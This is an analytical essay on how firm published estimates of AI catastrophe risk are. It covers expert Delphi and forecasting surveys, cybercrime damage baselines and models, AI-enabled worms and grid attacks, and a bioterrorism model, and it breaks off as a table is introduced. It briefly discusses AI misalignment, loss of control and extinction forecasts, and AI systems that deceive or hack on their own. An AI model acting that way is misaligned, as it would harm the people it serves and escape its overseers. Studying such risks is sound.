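Surveys let researchers ask hundreds of specialists about many harms at once and rank those harms directly, whereas underwriters can price only one disaster scenario at a time. The fullest attempt so far is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues published in June 2026. Its probabilities are high, but how alarming they should be depends on what the experts took "catastrophic" to mean.

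### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

The survey covered 24 risks, but each expert estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

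These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95 percent interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
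| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether a person misuses them or the AI system does harm on its own. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to build AI and taking too little care over safety. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation has its own category.

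The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

Many of the 18 risks overlap or would probably happen together, and Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures as if the risks were independent. Doing so would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85 percent or more.

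### What counts as catastrophic

The experts could call a harm catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. The catastrophic level, the highest on the scale, also included harms with no numerical threshold, such as the global collapse of democracy. Under the survey instructions published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the experts were to use the highest level when a harm reached different levels by different measures. Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than a thousand people and cost over $100 billion, would therefore count as catastrophic because of its cost.

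This means the ranking can reverse without any change in the experts' probabilities. Suppose that every power-centralization catastrophe costs exactly $100 billion. An 18.0 percent chance then gives an expected loss of $18 billion. Suppose also that one in 20 false-information catastrophes kills a million people, perhaps because they refuse a vaccine, and that the others cost $100 billion. The expected loss from false information is then $76 billion, so it ranks higher despite its lower probability.

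The order could just as easily reverse again. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If one in 100 power-centralization catastrophes were that bad, the expected loss would be $1.8 trillion.

The experts also seem to have disagreed about whether to add up losses over the five years. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceeded the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, a figure apparently reached by dividing $100 billion by five. AI would need to cause only 4 percent of cybercrime losses to reach that level, given the baseline of $500 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues use. An expert who read the question this way should have put the chance of catastrophe near 100 percent, while one who imagined a single enormous attack might have said 2 percent. The average of 21.0 percent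 could combine answers based on both readings.

Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would be catastrophic by this definition even if AI benefited society overall. The survey did not specify whether to subtract benefits, or whether to count only harm that would not have happened without AI. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the results announcement, Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they barely changed, the experts might be blaming AI for dangers that existed anyway.

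### What an average severity score hides

The study ranks risks by average severity, which MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how to calculate. If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the probabilities of the five levels, the score is

$$s = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

A risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent each of minor and substantial harm, 15 percent of severe harm and 5 percent of catastrophe scores 2.55.

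As in a risk matrix, each level of severity adds one point to the score, although the harm is many times greater at each level. Minor financial harm runs from $10,000 to $1 million, substantial harm from $1 million to $100 million, and catastrophic harm from $100 billion to $10 trillion or more. If typical losses at these three levels are $100,000, $10 million and $1 trillion, moving 5 percentage points of probability from minor to substantial raises the score by 0.05 and the expected loss by about $500,000. Moving 1.25 points from negligible to catastrophic raises the score by the same amount, but it raises the expected loss by $12.5 billion, about 25,000 times as much.

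The same 0.05 separates first place from fifth in the study. Scores of 3.49 and 3.44 alone are therefore not enough to determine which of two risks has the larger expected harm.

The averaging also affects how loss of control ranks. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigation lowers the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's) by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent. That implies a chance of about 17 percent under business as usual, compared with 12.8 percent for false information. Misalignment still ranks outside the top five because false information gets more of its score from moderate harms. Anyone who thinks the harms have a fat tail should care more about the chance of catastrophe than about the average.

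### How the categories and the raters affect the ranking

An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. Competition between developers is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons share one category, so the study cannot show whether the experts thought biology or cyber was worse. Loss of control has the opposite problem of being split across misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the loss of human agency.

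How finely the researchers divided a subject matters even more in another part of the survey, which asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization. Disinformation and influence got 22.1 percent, and the loss of a shared reality 21.6 percent. If these last two had been one category, between 22.1 and 43.7 percent of the experts would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both, so it could easily have come first. Weapons and cyberattacks might have dropped down the list if that category had been split in two. Even the top risk got only about twice the 12.5 percent that each risk would have received if the experts had chosen at random.

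The experts' concerns also differed from their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI was eighth among their concerns but 20th by severity, and false information was fifth by severity but not among the top five concerns. One likely reason is that everyone could name any risk as a concern, but only self-described specialists rated its severity. The number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. With 34 raters, one person switching from 0 to 100 percent moves the average by about 3 percentage points.

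People who specialise in a danger may understand it better, but they may also have specialised in it because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues say that their panel may be more concerned than AI experts in general. A fifth of the 826 people they are known to have invited completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. The reported intervals cover only the variation from one sample of experts to another, so they would be just as narrow if the whole profession were wrong.

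### Specialists and superforecasters

One way to check specialists' forecasts is to compare them with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained their reasons in writing and tried to persuade each other.

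The institute now also runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, the institute asked panelists for separate forecasts under slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table combines those results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with the tournament medians that Rose Hadshar and the institute report. Catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of people within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

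| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts in 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Catastrophe, experts in 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts in 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

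The tournament's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 percent among superforecasters to 0.35 percent among experts, far below the 21.5 percent in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournament's figures apply to about 800 million deaths instead of one million. The higher threshold could explain the gap between the Delphi figure and the experts' estimate. If each tenfold increase in the death toll made a disaster four times less likely, a 21.5 percent chance of a million deaths would imply a 0.4 percent chance of 800 million. The superforecasters' estimate would fit only if each tenfold increase made a disaster 14 times less likely.

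But the Delphi figures look high even beside forecasts for much smaller disasters. The 2026 panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave each of four separate risks a higher chance than that by 2030, although their threshold had the same dollar figure and a death toll of 1 million instead of 50.

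The most likely explanation is that many Delphi experts were adding up losses over several years or thinking about harms such as the collapse of democracy, while the 2026 panel was forecasting a single event. Another is that the Delphi study reports means and the other surveys report medians. If nine people say 2 percent and one says 90 percent, the median is 2 percent but the mean is 10.8 percent.

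Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, citing guidelines for dams. Engineers can estimate how often a dam will fail from its design and the history of similar dams, but the Delphi percentages summarise opinion, as Saeri and colleagues say in a note. The comparison with dams is a reason to investigate the risks urgently, but it doesn't show that AI has exceeded a limit engineers would recognise.

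In the tournament, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was about eight times as high. Disagreement about how soon AI will become powerful explains only some of this gap. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, able to replace human labour cheaply, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high. Sceptics in the tournament doubted that an AI system could kill people in very remote places or would have a reason to try, and expected humans to defend themselves.

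Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 12 percent for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored better partly because they could predict one another, which may only mean that they talk to each other a lot.

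The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another experiment, which brought together people at the two extremes. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. Discussion hardly changed either figure. The participants looked for events before 2030 that might settle the argument, but one of the best they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

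The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The institute also reports that the worried group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. The sceptics evidently think AI could be harmful, but they expect any disaster to come later or to take a different form.

### How early forecasts of AI progress turned out

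When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent.

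More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), participants predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

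These mistakes make the forecasts for rapid progress more relevant than those for slow progress. They are weaker evidence of which group is right about the danger. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate participants were about as worried about the long term as the rest. Someone can underestimate how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that people would stop a dangerous system in time. The forecasters also overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting clean hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did.

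### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people, but the respondents usually spend only a few minutes on each question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. The median answer was 5 percent for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10 percent for the chance that this would happen specifically because people could not control AI. The second possibility is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different researchers answered each question, and mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

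Wording also affected the researchers' forecasts of AI progress. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection bias and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned) as weaknesses of expert surveys. It also finds that successive surveys have moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI.

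Even professional forecasters can make mistakes in wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what panelists would believe in the future, but *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, reported the answers as the probability of the events themselves. The institute revised the announcement after readers noticed the error.

The median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction, from thousands of AI researchers, is good evidence that concern about extinction extends beyond a few activists. These researchers know how to build AI, but they have no special knowledge of how governments or armies would respond to a disaster, so their estimate is weak evidence that the chance is actually 5 percent.

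### Comparisons that hold up

Comparisons are most reliable when the same people make them using the same definition. General pessimism may raise all of a person's estimates without changing their order. It should also affect the 2026 forecasts for slow and rapid progress about equally, so the fivefold difference between those forecasts is more reliable than either figure. This supports the view that faster AI development is itself dangerous, whichever category the harm falls into.

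In the Delphi study, three risks ranked high on every measure: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralization. They were the only risks that were in the top five for both average severity and concern and also stayed above 10 percent with mitigation. Their order is much less certain, because the 3.5-point gap between 21.5 and 18.0 percent could easily be due to which experts happened to take part. The gap between 21.5 and 12.8 percent is probably too large for that, although differences in who rated each risk could still explain it.

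The result counts against ranking misuse far above gradual social harm, since the specialists ranked concentration of power beside weapons. It gives less support for ranking other gradual harms that high. The estimate for inequality and unemployment stayed above 10 percent with mitigation, at 11 percent, but it is not comparable with the 12 percent for weapons because lost wages can reach $100 billion without anyone dying.

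In these forecasts, the ranking also changes with the size of the disaster. For events that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, the 2026 panel most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, and put deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The superforecasters in 2022 thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. But they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and put engineered pathogens lower still. The extinction forecast gives some support to ranking loss of control first because of its worst outcome, though the question covered any way that AI might cause extinction, including misuse.

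The tournament's organisers also asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity, and both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought extinction from AI unlikely, possibly because they believed that other threats already received more money. When dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these threats, they ended up giving the most to reducing the threat from nuclear weapons.

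## How firm the estimates of cyber damage are

Cyber has the best-grounded damage estimates of any category. The people who answered these surveys had to rely on judgement because most of the disasters they considered have never happened, but cyberattacks happen every day. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the businesses in a 2025 British government survey had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, and that the FBI's internet crime centre received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024. Many of the losses are easy to price, since money left an account or a company paid to repair its systems. Researchers can also test hacking ability directly by having an AI model attack a simulated company network, whereas nobody can run a full test of whether a model could help start an epidemic. Even with these advantages, the best estimate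 of what cybercrime costs today, before any damage AI adds, could be five times too high.

### SaferAI's six steps

The research organisation SaferAI developed a general method for estimating AI risks and tried it on cyber first, partly because AI was already making matters worse there. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

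1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these four quantities for a world with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how the four quantities would change if an AI model reached a given score.
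6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The second step uses the expected-harm formula with the number of attempts split into two factors, so it multiplies four quantities. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 16, but only if all four errors went in the same direction. A computer simulation therefore draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to find how often the damage would exceed, say, $1 billion.

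The fifth step is the weakest, because nobody has measured how many more crimes follow from a higher test score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, but human experts estimated AI's effect on only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. To widen the coverage, Murray and colleagues also had language models simulate experts.

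The language models' estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the models often predicted much smaller increases than the people did. They also gave estimates with less uncertainty. Their estimates of total risk fell further below the human ones as the tasks AI could do became harder, so the agreement was worst for highly capable AI, where a forecast would be most useful. The comparison covers one of nine scenarios and measures only how closely the models' estimates match those of nine people, who may be wrong themselves.

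In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage. All four quantities contributed to the increase, and AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. One of their two indicators, a set of hacking exercises called Cybench, can also hardly distinguish one new AI model from another now. The best models solve about 93 percent of the exercises, according to Anterola and colleagues.

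Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. For cyber, they point out that actual losses can show that a numerical model is wrong. If the model predicts ten times as much damage and annual losses stay flat, researchers know to look for the mistake. But a much smaller rise could be serious and still go unnoticed, because nobody knows the present total very precisely.

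### Where the $500 billion comes from

The baseline of $500 billion a year comes from Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI, a research nonprofit, who reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own from three components.

| Component | Cost per year | Main evidence | A judgement it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of individuals | $200 billion | Survey of about 10,000 US adults in 2020 | The survey covered 30% of cybercrimes against individuals |
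| Losses and repair costs of businesses and institutions | $200 billion | Survey of 2,180 UK businesses in 2025 | A victim's total cost is three times that of its worst incident |
| Spending on prevention | $100 billion | Market research on security spending | Half of all security spending goes on prevention |

For businesses, the calculation starts with the 43 percent that had noticed a breach or attack. Of these, 16 percent suffered harm, and their worst incident cost an average of £8,260. That comes to about $726 per British business, including those that lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents and multiply it by the 1.4 million British businesses that have employees. They multiply again by 1.8 to include the public sector and by 32 to cover the world economy. The product is about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

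The tripling is a guess, as they acknowledge. If each victim's worst incident were the only one that cost anything, the total would be about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks an average victim notices in a year cost as much, it would be $1.2 trillion. They think the truth is nearer the lower figure, which is reasonable, because a few bad incidents usually account for most of the cost. The estimate also relies on cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so a single giant among them could change the average a lot.

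The worldwide estimate of $200 billion for individuals depends on even fewer people, largely the roughly 100 in the American survey who said they had lost money to bank or card fraud. The survey implied an average loss of $49 a year from six types of crime, and about $38 of this came from the 1.1 percent of people who had lost money to such fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues also divide by 30 percent to allow for crimes the survey left out, but elsewhere in the same report they give the share it covered as 14 percent for 2024. Using 14 percent would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion.

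That is still inside their 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the width of the interval matters when comparing AI's effect with a fixed threshold. Some AI companies have treated $100 billion in damage as catastrophic. If the baseline is $500 billion, a 20 percent increase would add that much, and Lukosiute and colleagues think criminals could plausibly achieve this by using AI to carry out existing kinds of attack more efficiently. But if the baseline is really $100 billion, cybercrime would have to double, and if it is $1 trillion, a 10 percent rise would be enough.

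Nobody could detect a 20 percent rise by comparing totals this uncertain. Repeating the same surveys every year would cancel some of the errors, but researchers would still have to separate AI's effect on crime from other influences. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in whom fraud gangs employ.

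The total also leaves out victims' distress and the suffering of people whom gangs hold captive and force to run scams. The UN has estimated that gangs may hold about 120,000 such people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. AI could reduce this suffering if gangs replaced their captives with software, or increase it if AI made each captive more profitable.

### Complaints and trillion-dollar projections

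Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024, about a thirtieth of GovAI's baseline. Most of those victims were American, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the US economy. In 2016, the head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that only 10 to 12 percent of victims file complaints, though the basis for this is unclear. Multiplying the reported losses by 3.8 to cover the rest of the world, and then by ten to account for unreported losses, gives about $630 billion. If 90 percent of victims reported their losses, the worldwide total would be only about $70 billion.

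The higher figure supports the $500 billion estimate less strongly than it seems to. It covers mainly stolen money, while GovAI's total also includes repairs and prevention. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain than people who lose a little, so multiplying by ten may overstate the losses.

The press and companies' marketing often cite a much larger number, the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures' projection that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. That is 21 times GovAI's baseline and roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Lukosiute and colleagues classify a similar figure, $9.5 trillion for 2024, as having no published method, and warn that security companies gain publicity from large numbers.

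A published method doesn't guarantee a firm estimate either. In 2018 the research organisation RAND produced three estimates, ranging from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. Two of its models calculated what the world would lose if attacks succeeded against everything exposed to them, without accounting for how likely that was. One of the two counted all assets as exposed, including cornfields. Such figures may help someone imagine a worst case, but they are useless as a baseline. With a baseline of $10.5 trillion, a 1 percent rise would pass the $100 billion threshold.

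### From the baseline to the harm AI adds

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause for each and how often they would succeed. Their main calculation assumes that the public could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume AI adds 20 percent, or 16 million. If 12 percent of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion.

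| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Share that succeed | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller businesses | 50,000 | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $12 billion |
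| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of advanced attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | **$67.9 billion** |

The first four rows are common crimes that need relatively little skill, and they account for $49.65 billion, or 73 percent of the total.

Hacking tests affect only the two rows with a 60 percent success rate. That rate comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No AI model had completed it before April 2026, when two did, and Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. A model that never finished would still add $49.9 billion by this calculation, so these tests, the best evidence about AI's abilities, determine only about a quarter of the result.

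Even for that quarter, the evidence is ambiguous. Anterola and colleagues multiply separate estimates for each stage of such an attack and get a success rate of 8.4 percent, a seventh of the test result. They do not resolve the conflict. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

Almost everything else in the table is their own assumption, as they acknowledge. They assumed, without measurements, that AI would increase phishing attempts by 20 percent. They also chose the number, success rate and cost of existing attacks so that the ten kinds would add up to $500 billion, so low-skill crime dominates because of how they built the model. The total rises with the baseline, from $13.6 billion at the bottom of GovAI's interval to $135.8 billion at the top.

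Some of these assumptions probably make the total too low. The table counts only extra attempts and leaves the success rate of existing attacks unchanged, though criminals who are already active could use AI too. If their success rates rose to the rates in the first six rows, those rows would add about $164 billion instead of $68 billion. Fully automated attacks could also increase the number of attempts by far more than 20 percent.

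The figure for advanced attacks already looks out of date. Anterola and colleagues assumed in July that a model at the level of Mythos Preview would give elite attackers little help. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, which makes that assumption doubtful for the newest models. If the extra attempts against hardened organisations and software suppliers succeeded as often as existing ones do, they would add about $3 billion a year instead of $0.24 billion. The total would still change only slightly.

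Anterola and colleagues are confident only that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion a year in damage from attacks. This claim is fairly safe, since the estimates of extra attempts, taken together, would have to be almost 70 times too high to make it false. Society may not be worse off by that amount, because the table leaves out what defenders do with the same AI.

### Counting the defenders

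The same AI model can find flaws for attackers to exploit and for defenders to repair, and banks and email providers can use AI to recognise fraud. Anterola and colleagues say that, in their judgement, these defences are most advanced against common crimes. If defensive AI prevented half of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that crime, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

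But defensive AI would also stop attacks by criminals who don't use AI. In this model, the existing crime in the first four rows costs $260 billion a year. Preventing 19 percent of it would save $49.4 billion, almost exactly what AI adds in those rows, and preventing more would leave society better off. Nobody knows whether defenders will prevent more or less than 19 percent, so AI could either raise or lower the total cost of common cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues also accept that the effect could be beneficial.

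The benefits would probably be uneven. Large companies and rich countries do most of the security spending, while hospitals, small businesses and poorer countries may not be able to afford the best AI defences. If AI saved banks $30 billion a year and cost hospitals $20 billion, total damage would fall by $10 billion. But attacks on hospitals could kill patients, and the baseline doesn't include a value for those deaths.

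### Worms and blackouts

We can learn very little about the largest attacks from these calculations. The two most destructive kinds in Anterola and colleagues' model, attacks on critical infrastructure and on a whole country's systems, together add only about $10 million a year. In July 2026, GovAI published two reports that examine extreme attacks more closely.

The first concerns worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion, and ask how much damage worse versions could have done. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours until an accidental kill switch halted it after seven hours. If damage had kept pace with infections, it would have reached $210 billion had the worm run for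 eight more hours, and $3.9 trillion had it run for 13 more.

Halstead and Righetti reject the higher figures. Five hours should not make a nearly twentyfold difference to a damage estimate, because people would disconnect their computers as news of the attack spread, and a company that has already stopped work loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining machines. In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that similar hypothetical attacks would cause between $85 billion and $193 billion in damage. Because security has improved since 2017, Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for an attack today and $10 billion as a lower limit.

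The probability is harder to estimate. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with only 17 to 21 respondents in each round. In their scenario, freely available AI with no safeguards lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the rare tools that such worms require. The median respondent thought this would roughly triple the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. That matches Karnofsky's rough judgement of 2024, but Halstead and Righetti thank Karnofsky for help with their work, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

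A separate calculation, based on attackers' abilities and willingness, gave a smaller estimate, with AI adding roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. Depending on which method is right, damage from such extreme attacks could be a small fraction of the total from everyday attacks or comparable to it. Respondents disagreed especially about how willing governments would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers already are.

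Events in 2026 have changed the likely timing of the damage more than its likely size. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help by 2031 and the median superforecaster by 2029, but both answered before Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative. They don't think AI gives hackers this much help yet, because no version of the model without strong safeguards was public when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would. Scientific American describes a laboratory prototype of an AI-powered worm that can learn instead of relying on a single weakness, so future worms may not need the rare tools.

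The second report, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. Attackers would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, so no single advance in AI would make this easy. An AI model that let less skilled people do all this would probably be more dangerous in other ways. GovAI therefore thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards. Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage appear much easier, and GovAI thinks they may be a better trigger.

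Estimates of the damage from a blackout also vary widely. In 2015 Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined a cyberattack that left 93 million Americans without power and cost as much as $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. That is ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people, so the two estimates must differ in other assumptions, such as how long the power stays off and which later losses count. Fortune (2015) reports that Lloyd's gave the scenario a benchmark likelihood of 1 in 200. If that means a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing the full $1 trillion, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. The benchmark is weak evidence of how likely this attack is, though, because insurers commonly use 1 in 200 as a standard for how extreme a disaster they should prepare for.

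The record so far is fairly reassuring. McDonnell reports in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026) that the US grid had avoided a large-scale breach as of March 2026, although an energy official said it was becoming more exposed as it expanded. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several past blackouts, found no significant civil unrest, and notes that people can often reverse the damage from a cyberattack. These findings count somewhat against Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which a blackout brings down a society, though in that scenario people have already lost trust in their governments.

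The governments with the best hackers may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack on the grid. GovAI thinks that outside a war, they hold back mainly because they fear retaliation or escalation. If so, the probability of the worst attacks depends more on whether those governments go to war than on what AI can do, and hacking tests can't measure the chance of war.

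## How firm the estimates of biological damage are

Ordinary cyberattacks are so common that researchers can estimate their cost from surveys, and only the extreme ones are very hard to judge. A single epidemic could kill millions of people, but deliberate biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to measure how often people try, how often they succeed or how much harm a success does. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, puts the number of biological attacks at "less than a couple dozen throughout all of history". Averaging that record would make biology one of the smallest risks, while the estimates that put it near the top all concern events that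 have never happened.

### A model of the lone attacker

Luca Righetti, who also worked on GovAI's estimates for cybercrime and worms, modelled one narrow danger: an individual, or a group of up to five, who deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

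$A$ is the number of people with enough money to try, $L$ is the share who could make the pathogen in a laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those whom nobody would catch or otherwise stop. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year. $E$ is the chance that a release turns into an epidemic, and $D$ is the average number of deaths if it does. Righetti puts $E$ at 20 percent and $D$ at 2.5 million.

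Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. With its help, the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points. It also helps them write a plan that security experts judge satisfactory. The table gives the inputs without and with such a system, and the last row gives their product for each group.

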